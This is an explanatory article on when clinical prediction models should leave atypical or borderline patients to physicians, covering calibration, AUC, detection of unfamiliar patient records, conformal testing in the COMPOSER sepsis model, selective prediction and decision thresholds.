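# When clinical prediction models should defer to physicians on atypical patients and borderline risks

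## What counts as an atypical patient, a borderline risk and a deferral

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's recorded data into a probability of a diagnosis or outcome, such as infection or death. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical 54-year-old with a traumatic brain injury. CRASH, an online calculator for such injuries, estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Suppose the physician at the bedside expects the patient to do well. Should the calculator's estimate or the physician's judgement determine what the family is told and how intensively the patient is treated?

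When a clinical prediction model should defer to a physician depends on whether the patient resembles those whose records were used to build it, how close the estimated risk is to the level at which treatment would change, and whether physicians do better than the model with this kind of patient.

### How a model arrives at a risk estimate

Developers build prediction models from data on past patients whose outcomes they know. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used data from 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Ultrasound found a clot in 1,146 of them, or 19%. The models used six predictors: age, sex, a blood test for D-dimer (a fragment that dissolving clots leave behind), a previous thrombosis, active cancer, and whether some other diagnosis was at least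 as likely. The last predictor is a clinical judgement, so the models already include some of the physician's thinking.

Logistic regression, the most familiar of the five techniques they tried, multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get a score *s*. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts this score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, −2 gives about 12% and 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Random forests and neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but they also take a new patient's six values and return a probability.

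The risk estimate describes a group. Two people with the same six values get the same estimate, however else they differ. Each person also belongs to many groups (people of that age, people with that injury, people treated in that hospital), and each group has its own frequency of the outcome. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) uses it to explain why valid models can give one person very different risks, and raises the possibility that nobody has a single true risk. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can measure an individual probability. Data can refute a model only by showing that its average estimate is wrong for a large enough group.

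### Calibration, AUC and the single patient

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients and 10 of them have the outcome, the model is well calibrated at that level, but if 20 have it, the model underestimates the risk.

AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher estimate than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might estimate risks of 80% and 30% for two patients with a clot, and 40% and 10% for two without. The patient with the clot has the higher estimate in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving all four estimates would leave the AUC at 0.75 because the order stays the same, but it would make a well-calibrated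 model poorly calibrated.

The difference between ranking patients correctly and estimating their risk correctly affects who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a validation of two cardiovascular risk models in two million British patients. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% ten-year risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for QRISK2. A recent review of heart-surgery models, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, reports that calibration is still the performance measure that studies of machine-learning models most often omit. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a review of 34 studies and 33,657 patients, found that surgeons, too,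 ranked patients well by their risk of dying after an operation but consistently overestimated that risk.

A model can do well on both measures and still be badly wrong about a small group. If a model estimates a 30% risk for each of 1,000 patients and 300 of them have the outcome, it is perfectly calibrated at 30%. But if 20 of those patients share a rare feature and 16 of the 20 have the outcome, the risk in that group is 80%. The other 980 have a risk of 29%, so the 20 barely change the overall rate. Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" for estimates that are right for every combination of predictor values, and they call it a utopian goal.

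Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much an individual's risk estimate depends on how the model was built. They identified 594 defensible ways to build a model for ovarian cancer, varying the technique, the handling of measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. They then fitted each version to 100 random samples and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. When each training sample contained 10,000 synthetic patients generated from real records, the average AUC was above 0.9, but the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. When only the random sample varied, the span was 4 points, so collecting more data of the same kind would barely narrow the overall range.

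Hospitals do not run 59,400 models, and Barreñada and colleagues accept that a single model can improve decisions across a population even if its estimates for individual patients are unreliable. A wide spread in the models' estimates also does not imply that a physician's estimate would have been more accurate.

### Three kinds of atypical patient

Some patients are atypical because their recorded data are rare in the training data, though each value may be ordinary on its own. In the thrombosis data, 10% of patients had cancer and 6% had had a previous clot. If the two were unrelated, about 34 of the 6,087 patients would have both, giving a model few examples to learn from. Riley and colleagues note that estimates are less certain for people with uncommon combinations of predictor values. Software can recognise these patients in advance by comparing a new record with the old ones. Such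 records can arise from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, and populations that change over time (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*).

Other patients have an ordinary record that lacks a decisive fact. Someone with a swollen leg may have had major surgery two weeks ago, which raises the risk of a clot. Surgery is not among the six predictors, so the estimate is the same as it would be without the operation, and comparing the record with the training data will show nothing unusual. The physician who took the history can recognise the problem because the surgery is private information, meaning a fact available at the bedside but absent from the model's data.

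Some patients die even though their record was ordinary and their physician knew of nothing alarming. Barreñada and colleagues point out that two patients with identical values in the best possible model can still have different outcomes, and that this does not invalidate the prediction. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 2%, about 20 of them will have the outcome, and nobody can pick out those 20 beforehand. If a study counts every patient the model got wrong as atypical, no deferral rule could use its definition, because the decision to defer comes before the outcome is known.

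An outcome that seems a surprise today may later prove to reflect a missing fact. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that when patients with and without an outcome look alike in the data, one explanation is that the data lack some relevant feature. A new blood test might supply that feature and let a physician recognise some of these patients in advance. Until someone has the test result, though, there is no reason to treat them differently.

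### Three kinds of borderline case

A near-even estimate is a predicted probability close to 50%. The brain-injury patient's 59% is fairly close. Such an estimate does not necessarily make the decision hard, even though it sounds like a sign of ignorance.

A borderline risk is one close to the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given the harms and benefits. This threshold may be far from 50%. Yusufujiang and colleagues used a threshold of 2% for suspected thrombosis, because a missed clot can kill. At that threshold, a patient with a 2.1% risk is borderline, while one with a 50% risk clearly needs further investigation. For statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, the usual threshold is a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* notes that an uncertainty interval from 30%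 to 95% might be acceptable there, since treatment would be recommended at every value in it, whereas the narrower interval from 5% to 30%, which spans the threshold, might not be.

An estimate can also count as borderline if refitting the model would change it. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, fitted a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack to 300 patients, 21 of whom died. They then refitted it repeatedly to random samples drawn with replacement from the same 300. For a patient whose original estimate was 50%, the refitted models gave estimates from 10% to 80%. When they used all 40,830 patients in the dataset, refitting moved the average estimate by less than a third of a percentage point.

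Models can disagree widely about a patient's risk without making the decision uncertain. One patient in the thrombosis study had a risk of 36% by logistic regression, 37% by neural network and 3% by random forest, all above the 2% decision threshold. For patient 195, three models with the same AUC of 0.84 gave risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, which fall on both sides of the threshold. The 2.8% came from ridge regression, which had a specificity of zero at that threshold because it put every patient without a clot above 2%. The disagreement therefore reflects that model's calibration at low risks more than anything about patient 195.

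Riley and colleagues give an example in which the estimate is both unstable and close to the threshold. A man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, which favors a biopsy. Averaging over the uncertainty in the equation's weights gives 4.7%, which does not.

### Deferral and related terms

Deferral means that the model, or a rule built on it, leaves a case to the physician. Selective prediction means withholding a model's output when there is reason to think it is unreliable. The idea goes back at least to 1970, when engineers called it the reject option. Hendrickx and colleagues sort the methods by whether they reject ambiguous cases or novel ones. An override is a physician's decision not to follow the model's recommendation. A second opinion adds another judgement without replacing the first, and someone then has to reconcile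 the two.

All four could occur in the brain-injury patient's case. If a hospital set the calculator to withhold predictions between 40% and 60%, that would be selective prediction. If its protocol then assigned the decision to the treating physician, that would be deferral. A physician who went against a recommendation based on the 59% would be overriding it. A neurosurgeon asked by the physician to assess the case afresh would be giving a second opinion.

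Usage in the literature is looser. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) treats "selective prediction" and "AI deferral" as names for the same design. Clinicians in its experiment read the message "the model defers to you" wherever a prediction was missing. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) describes models that abstain, automatically or semi-automatically, when uncertainty is high.

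The difference between deferral and override matters most for atypical patients. A deferral rule uses only the patient's record, so it can flag rare data but can't account for a fact missing from the record. A physician who knows that fact has to override the model without being prompted.

### When deferral can help

A patient can remain hard to judge after the model withholds an unreliable estimate. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, criticises classical selective prediction for this reason, arguing that a clinic has to know both whether the model should abstain and whether the person who takes over is likely to improve the outcome. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* describes the corresponding rule, which is to automate a diagnosis only if the model's expected error is lower than the human's. Developers can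 estimate the human error from the clinician's accuracy on similar earlier patients, or by training a second network to predict where experts will disagree.

Deferral therefore helps only if physicians are more accurate than the model on the deferred cases, regardless of which is more accurate across all patients. Suppose a rule defers the 100 patients for whom a model's predictions are least certain, and the model would have got 40 of them wrong. If physicians get 30 of the same 100 wrong, deferral prevents ten errors. If they get 45 wrong, deferral adds five errors, even though the rule correctly identified the cases where the model performs worst.

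Studies of outcome prediction rarely include physicians' own predictions for comparison with the model's. Lee (2020), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?*, contrasted them with studies of medical imaging, where radiologists' readings are available from routine work. Physicians in other specialties seldom write down a forecast, so researchers have to collect forecasts specifically for their studies. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research* counted 594 prediction studies using open intensive-care data, and the comparisons it describes are with existing clinical scores. A systematic review, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, found only 41 studies that directly compared prognostic models with clinicians' judgement, 39 of them at high risk of bias. For diagnosis, Sanders,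 Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies with 46 comparisons. In 36 of the 46, the rule and the clinicians missed similar proportions of diagnoses.

Existing comparisons of models and clinicians usually cover a whole sample. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure*, a study of very small newborns, the model scored 79 out of 100 and the median clinician 52. The margin is large, but it doesn't show who would have done better on the ten infants for whom the model's predictions were least certain.

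## Why models err on atypical patients and how such patients are detected

Software can look for patients whose recorded data are rare in the training data, but it can't look for patients who are atypical because of a decisive fact missing from their records. Deferring to physicians only when the estimated risk is near 50% would miss many patients with rare data, because a model can assign a risk close to 0% or 100% to someone quite unlike the patients it was trained on.

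### Why estimates go wrong for unusual patients

One reason models err on atypical patients is that the data contain few similar patients. In the thrombosis study, for example, about 34 patients might have had both active cancer and a previous clot. If 10 of them had a new clot, the observed risk would be 29%, but with so few patients the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 46%. Logistic regression adds one weight for cancer and one for a previous clot, both estimated mostly from patients with only one of the two, so it doesn't need a separate estimate for the small group. If the combination is more dangerous than the sum implies, the model underestimates the risk for all 34.

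Rare outcomes cause the same shortage in much larger datasets. In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) built a model to predict strokes among 16,618 patients in hospital with an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one). They had 198 pieces of information on each patient, but only 85 patients had a stroke. Such data contain a lot of information about low-risk patients but very little about high-risk ones.

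Patients at a new hospital can differ from those in a model's training data. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, examined this with Dutch records of a procedure that replaces a diseased heart valve through a thin tube, usually inserted through an artery in the groin. They used data from the five hospitals with the most patients, a total of 10,693, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic model to four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. Doctors at Hospital 5 used the groin artery in only 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere, so the model tested there was trained on relatively few patients treated by other routes.

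Hospital 5 also had a lower death rate than its patients' records could explain. The rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals, and it rose only to 2.8% when the researchers reweighted its patients to match the others on the recorded predictors. Its patients apparently had different risks from patients with similar records at the other hospitals, perhaps because of differences in care or in unrecorded illnesses. A hospital can detect this kind of change only by following outcomes, not by comparing new records with old ones.

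Both kinds of change can happen over time. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) give the example of Covid-19, which brought combinations of symptoms that might never have occurred in earlier models' training data. They also mention slower causes, such as new treatment protocols and changes in the population a hospital serves.

### A confident estimate with no data behind it

A model can assign a patient a very high or very low risk without data to support the estimate. Suppose developers fit a logistic model for death from severe infection, with body temperature *T* as the only predictor, to patients with temperatures from 37°C to 41°C. The fitted score is *s* = −2 + (*T* − 38), which converts to a risk of 5% at 37°C, 27% at 39°C and 73% at 41°C. Suppose also that these estimates closely match the observed death rates in that range.

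A patient then arrives with a temperature of 34°C. The score is −6 and the estimated risk is 0.25%, far below any threshold at which a physician would act. No training patient had a temperature near 34°C, so the estimate comes entirely from extending the fitted line downwards, as if a lower temperature always meant a lower risk. In severe infection, however, a low temperature often signals danger. The patient at 40°C has an estimated risk near 50% but is well within the range of the training data.

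Other types of model fail differently in this situation. A random forest sorts patients into groups by a series of cut-offs and averages the outcomes within each group. It would group the patient at 34°C with the coldest training patients and estimate a risk of about 5%, which is no better supported than 0.25%. Ulmer and colleagues explain that neural networks divide the space of possible records into regions that can extend indefinitely, so a network can give a confident estimate however far a patient is from the training data.

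They demonstrated this by multiplying one randomly chosen measurement in intensive-care records by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most models became more certain, not less, as the values grew more extreme. The models' uncertainty was much worse than guessing at distinguishing corrupted records from intact ones.

### Measuring distance from the training data

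Since the estimate can be misleading, many detection methods ignore it and look at the record. The simplest measure how far a patient lies from the training patients, taking into account which values usually go together. One standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For two measurements *x* and *y*, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, with correlation *r* between them, the squared distance is

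*d*² = (*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²).

Suppose upper and lower blood-pressure readings have a correlation of 0.8. A patient with both readings 1.5 standard deviations above average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.5 from the average patient. If the upper reading is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the lower reading is 1.5 below, the squared distance is 22.5. Neither reading is unusual alone, but the second combination is very rare.

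An autoencoder can detect more complicated patterns. It is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. Developers train it on the patients used to develop the model, so it reconstructs unfamiliar records less accurately. The software flags a new patient as unfamiliar if the reconstruction error exceeds a cut-off. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set theirs at the 90th percentile of errors in the development data, so 10% of the original patients would count as unfamiliar. A hospital needs only the trained autoencoder to apply this test, so developers don't have to share the original patients' records.

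In the heart-valve study, prediction error rose with distance at all five test hospitals. At Hospital 4 it rose gradually over most of the range, then sharply in the most unfamiliar tenth of patients. The model performed about as expected there once the researchers reweighted the patients to resemble the development data, although a conventional validation would have suggested that it was poor. They concluded that the hospitals that supplied its data could still use the model, provided that software withheld predictions for very unfamiliar patients. A substantial share of patients at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5 fell beyond the cut-off, and the researchers recommend adapting the model itself for use there.

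The increase in error may overstate how much worse the model did on unfamiliar patients. The study's main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for death and 0 for survival). This score rises with the frequency of the outcome even when every estimate is correct. A model that correctly gives everyone in a group a 3% risk scores 0.029, and one that correctly gives everyone a 10% risk scores 0.09. Unfamiliar heart-valve patients may well have been sicker, which would account for some of the difference. There was also a difference in AUC, which does not depend on the death rate in this way, so the unfamiliar patients do seem to have been harder to rank by risk.

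How well these methods detect unfamiliar patients depends on how much those patients differ from the ones in the training data. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested 24 detectors on two American intensive-care datasets, MIMIC-IV, with 18,180 patients after filtering, and eICU, with 54,826. In the easy tests, the unfamiliar patients came from the other dataset. In the hard tests, they came from the same dataset but belonged to a group absent from the training data, such as patients aged 70 or younger when all the training patients were over 70. The autoencoder's AUC for telling unfamiliar from familiar patients was as follows:

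| Unfamiliar patients | Training data from eICU | Training data from MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| From the other collection | 0.965 | 0.998 |
| Aged 70 or younger | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| From other ethnic groups | 0.551 | – |
| First admitted to another type of unit | – | 0.794 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.5 separates the groups no better than chance. This is not necessarily dangerous, because a model built for 65-year-olds may work for 75-year-olds if their records and risks are similar. A model can also predict well on records that are obviously unfamiliar. Ulmer and colleagues found almost no overlap between eICU and MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston collection, yet models trained on either one to predict hospital death performed well on the other.

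When Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of the MIMIC-III training data, the detectors barely did better than guessing at identifying these patients. The models also predicted their deaths with an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients generally. A hospital relying on those detectors would have deferred few of these patients to physicians, despite the poor predictions.

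### Disagreement among refitted models

Another method is to refit the model many times, as Riley and Collins did for heart-attack deaths, and flag a new patient if the resulting estimates vary widely. This could help detect atypical patients because the estimates should vary most where there are few data to constrain them.

In the temperature example, suppose refitting leaves the score at 38°C unchanged but varies the weight on each degree from 0.8 to 1.2. The estimated risk then ranges from 40% to 60% for the patient at 40°C and from 0.1% to 0.5% for the patient at 34°C. The colder patient's score varies twice as much, but converting scores to probabilities shrinks the differences between very low scores. A rule that flags disagreement among the refitted models' risk estimates would therefore flag the familiar patient at 40°C and miss the unfamiliar one at 34°C. Refitting also can't reveal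 the underlying mistake, because predicted risk rises steadily with temperature in every version of the model.

Ulmer and colleagues tested several versions of this approach on 21,139 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU. Some combined separately trained networks, some trained each network on a different sample, and some varied the weights within a single network. The researchers removed one clinically meaningful group at a time from the training data, such as women, Black patients, people admitted for planned treatment or people with epilepsy, and checked whether uncertainty was then higher for that group. In MIMIC-III, the methods reliably identified only newborns, whose records differed from the rest on more measurements than any other group's. The autoencoder also had trouble with most groups, though less than the other methods did.

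One method that varied the weights was better at spotting corrupted measurements, but it predicted deaths with an AUC of only about 0.6. The researchers suspect that its versions disagreed because they fitted the data poorly. For a hospital, some warning about strange records would not justify worse predictions for everyone else.

These results are from 2020, and those from the later benchmark differ somewhat. Transformers, a newer network design, were much less likely to be confident about unfamiliar records, and measuring distance within a trained network's internal representation worked better than using its predicted probabilities. Every method still had difficulty detecting the groups closest to the training data.

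### Comparing two estimates from the same data

In 2020 Myers and colleagues proposed an "unreliability score" that compares a model's estimate with a second estimate derived from the same training data. If the two differ greatly, the data are not enough to determine the patient's risk. They tested the score on GRACE, a widely used model that estimates the chance of dying within six months of an acute coronary syndrome.

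They began with the 13,777 patients in the GRACE development data, of whom 7.5% died. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the patients who died and another to those who survived. From each distribution they generated at least a million artificial patients, calculated every one's GRACE estimate, and counted how often each estimate occurred. For an estimate *p*, the ratio *β* is the frequency of *p* among the artificial patients who died divided by its frequency among those who survived. Bayes' rule combines *β* with the overall death rate *π* to give the second estimate, *q*:

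*q* = *πβ* / (*πβ* + 1 − *π*).

The unreliability score is the absolute difference between *p* and *q*. Suppose GRACE gives a patient a 40% risk, and that this estimate is four times as common among the artificial patients who died as among those who survived. With a death rate of 7.5%, *q* is about 24% and the unreliability score is about 0.16. In the GRACE data, the most unreliable 1% of predictions had scores above 0.11, so this patient's prediction would be among them.

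On 29,286 other patients from the same registry, GRACE was well calibrated for the half with lower unreliability scores. For the half with higher scores, it overestimated the risk of death and ranked patients somewhat less well. For the 1% with the highest scores, it underestimated the risk, and *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a plain-language account of the study, describes its ranking as close to random guessing. A physician who saw the warning would therefore know to distrust the estimate but might not know whether to raise or lower it.

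High unreliability scores were more common among patients with high predicted risks because the second estimate, *q*, tends to stay low when the outcome is rare. If only 1% of patients have the outcome, *β* must reach 99 before *q* reaches 50%, so a high GRACE estimate is likely to be far from *q*. Myers and colleagues consider this appropriate because a model has few examples from which to estimate high risks when deaths are rare. In their calculations for an outcome that affects half of patients, scores were slightly higher for predictions near 0% and 100% than for those near 50%.

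The same formula limits what the method can reveal about atypical patients. Since *β* depends only on the GRACE estimate, two patients with the same estimate get the same unreliability score, however different their records are. The method is useful for identifying levels of predicted risk that deserve suspicion, but it can't identify unusual patients within a level. (An earlier form of the score used the whole record, but the researchers replaced it with one that was easier to calculate.) *Toward Clinically Useful AI* concludes that patients with high scores are poorly represented in the data, but this calculation does not establish that. Some of the loss of ranking ability may also come from grouping patients with similar estimates, since a model can hardly rank people when it gives them nearly the same risk.

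A low score does not make a prediction trustworthy either. Myers and colleagues note that the two estimates can agree because the recorded predictors carry little information about a patient's risk. In their second test, the stroke model was worse at ranking patients by risk among those with the most unreliable predictions, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant. The test included only 85 strokes.

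### Conformal testing and the COMPOSER sepsis model

Conformal testing measures how unusual a new patient is compared with a reference set of earlier patients. The software scores each patient, including the new one, on how poorly they match the others. It then calculates the share of the reference set that matches at least as poorly as the new patient. If 30 of 1,000 reference patients do, the share is 0.03, which is below a cut-off of 0.05, so the software would treat the new patient as unfamiliar.

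Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, built this test into COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. COMPOSER makes hourly predictions from 40 variables, including vital signs, blood tests and age. The first part of the network gives less weight to older measurements and condenses the record into a shorter list of numbers. The second part compares this list with two reference sets, one from hours when sepsis was developing and one from hours when it was not, measuring similarity by the angle between lists. If the list matches neither set closely enough, COMPOSER labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Otherwise, the third part estimates the risk of sepsis.

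The developers chose the reference sets by searching for the limits on missing data and prediction error that gave the best performance, with extra weight on catching sepsis. An indeterminate label can therefore mean that the patient is medically unusual or that the record is missing too much data.

The test withheld a large share of predictions. In intensive care, COMPOSER labelled 25% to 28% of hours without sepsis and 12% to 14% of hours with sepsis as indeterminate. In emergency departments, the shares were 14% to 16% and 7% to 10%, respectively. Across the study's six groups of patients, a median of only 1.1% of those with sepsis had every prediction that might have warned of it withheld.

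At a hospital that supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, about 85% fewer than the 0.296 produced by a simpler neural network. Withholding a quarter of predictions at random would achieve a much smaller reduction. But the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's method of weighting old measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conformal test. The share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with so large a fall in false alarms unless correct alarms also fell sharply.

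Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how clinicians should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating cases with many missing measurements, for which the software might recommend further blood tests. If the software gives no prediction and doesn't explain why, clinicians could easily assume the patient is at low risk.

Two emergency departments in San Diego later used COMPOSER to alert nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after. In-hospital mortality was 9.5% after the alerts began, compared with 11.4% predicted without them by a statistical model that adjusted for trends over time and changes in the patients. The estimated reduction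 was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 additional survivors.

Much of that estimate depends on the statistical model. Actual mortality before the alert's introduction was 10.3%, so the unadjusted fall was 0.8 points. Mortality fell significantly at one department but not at the other. The researchers did not randomise patients and had no comparison group from the same months. They also did not measure the effects on patients without sepsis, who may have received unnecessary antibiotics. Because the study evaluated the alert as a whole, including the nurses' response, it can't show whether the indeterminate label helped anyone.

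*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that separates unfamiliar patients from familiar ones with uncertain risks. It still uses the conformal test to reject unfamiliar records. If it accepts a record but the risk falls within a range where alarms are often wrong, a language model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as a blood clot in the lung.

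Conformal methods can also flag a patient whose record is not unusual. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* reports a model for death from sepsis that refers patients to a clinician when both survival and death remain plausible. COMPOSER, by contrast, withholds a prediction when a record matches neither reference set.

### Withholding the least certain estimates

The simplest form of selective prediction withholds the estimates closest to 50%, without a separate detector. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested this with models that detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The test patients came from the same source as the training patients, so the results concern rare conditions more than unfamiliar kinds of patients. For MedFuse, the main model,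 the average AUC was 0.739 when it made a prediction for everyone and 0.705 when averaged over different amounts of withholding. Withholding the least certain predictions should have improved performance, but for many conditions performance stagnated or declined.

The researchers attribute this to calibration that differs between patients with and without a condition. MedFuse's average calibration error, the typical gap between its estimates and observed frequencies, was about 2 percentage points overall, but 49 points among patients who had the condition and 9 among those who did not. Selective prediction worked worst for the conditions with the largest calibration errors among affected patients, and the same relationship appeared in two other models with different designs.

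The 49-point gap does not by itself show that the model is poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a larger gap among affected patients. Imagine that 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition. A perfectly calibrated model gives 900 patients a risk of 2%, of whom 18 have it, and the other 100 a risk of 32%, of whom 32 have it. The 50 affected patients have an average estimated risk of about 21%, but the observed frequency among them is 100% by definition, so the average gap is 79 points. One would expect a large gap of this kind for any rare condition that is hard to detect.

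AUC can also fall when the model is well calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 32% and 900 patients a risk of 2%. If it withholds the 100 estimates nearest 50%, the remaining patients all have the same estimate, so the AUC drops from 0.78 to 0.5 (counting ties as half). Sending those 100 patients to a physician might still be sensible, since they include 32 of the 50 cases. Lechuga López and colleagues show that withholding uncertain predictions does not necessarily improve how well a model ranks the remaining patients. Whether it leaves the remaining patients worse off depends on how many cases are among them and on what the physician does with the patients whose predictions were withheld.

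They also tried to correct the problem. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that pulls all estimates towards or away from 50%, left the selective AUC at 0.705 because it doesn't change which estimates are closest to 50%. Giving more weight to patients with rare conditions during training raised the AUC to 0.764 but increased the overall calibration error from 2.1 to 4.9 points. For individual conditions, the gains across the three models were mostly small and rarely statistically significant.

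## What a near-even risk estimate does and does not tell

A hospital that withholds the risk estimates closest to 50% may be withholding correct ones. If a well-calibrated model estimates a 50% risk of infection for each of 1,000 patients, about 500 of them will be infected. The estimates are correct, but they don't help a physician tell those 500 from the others.

### Why a correct 50% is hard to use

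The best guess from a probability *p* alone is the more likely outcome, and it is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Among 100 patients with a 2% risk, guessing that none will have the outcome is wrong for about two. Among 100 patients with a 50% risk, any guess is wrong for about 50, more than at any other level of risk. A rule that defers near-even estimates to physicians will therefore send them many patients for whom the model's best guess is wrong. Physicians who know only what is in the record will also be wrong about half of these patients.

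An estimate of 50% is informative about a patient unless half of all patients have the outcome. In the thrombosis study, 19% of patients had a clot, so a calibrated model with no information about a patient would estimate 19%. The odds of a clot are about 0.23 at 19% and 1 at 50%, more than a fourfold increase.

Riley and colleagues suggest that a physician can explain a 30% risk of dying within five years by saying that of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 30 would die and 70 would still be alive. At 50%, the two groups are the same size, so the patient learns that the danger is serious but not which outcome to expect.

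### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a new blood test divides the 1,000 patients with a 50% risk into 500 with a 10% risk and 500 with a 90% risk. The best guess is now wrong for about 100 patients instead of 500. The original estimate was correct for the whole group, but much of the uncertainty came from not having the test result. If no test or question could divide the patients further, the remaining uncertainty would be due to chance.

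Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic. Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty by source. Estimation uncertainty comes from having data on a limited number of patients, model uncertainty from the developers' choice of technique and predictors, and applicability uncertainty from differences in how hospitals measure things and which populations they treat. Collecting data on more patients mainly reduces estimation uncertainty, as their ovarian-cancer models showed.

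A model can have almost no estimation uncertainty and still leave most of the variation in outcomes unexplained. The heart-attack model fitted to 40,830 patients hardly changed when researchers refitted it. Yet according to *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, its eight predictors, including age, sex and blood pressure, explained only about 21% of the variation in who died.

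The other 79%, which the paper treats as irreducible, is irreducible only for a model limited to those eight predictors. A scan or a bedside observation might explain some of the remaining variation, whereas another 40,000 records with the same eight entries would explain hardly any. A physician with information the model lacks can therefore reduce uncertainty that looks like pure chance from the model's data.

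### Where the decision threshold comes from

Whether to treat a patient is a different question from whether the patient probably has the disease. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who needs it and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't, both measured in the same units and compared with giving no treatment. A patient with probability *p* of having the disease gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain from treatment is

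*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* = (*B* + *H*)(*p* − *t*), where *t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The gain is positive when *p* is above *t*, which makes *t* the decision threshold.

If *H* is 1 and *B* is 9 for an infection, failing to treat an infected patient is nine times as bad as treating an uninfected one, and the treatment threshold is 1/10, or 10%. For a patient with a 50% risk, the expected gain from treatment is 10 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 4, so treatment is clearly the better choice even though the infection is as likely to be absent as present. For a patient with an 11% risk, the expected gain is only 0.1, so the decision is close even though the patient probably isn't infected.

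A near-even estimate is also a borderline risk only if *H* and *B* are about equal. Most of the thresholds above imply that *H* and *B* are far from equal. Since *B*/*H* = (1 − *t*)/*t*, a 2% threshold for investigating suspected thrombosis implies that the benefit of finding a clot is 49 times the harm of a needless investigation. The ratio is 9 for the 10% statin threshold and 19 for the 5% prostate biopsy threshold.

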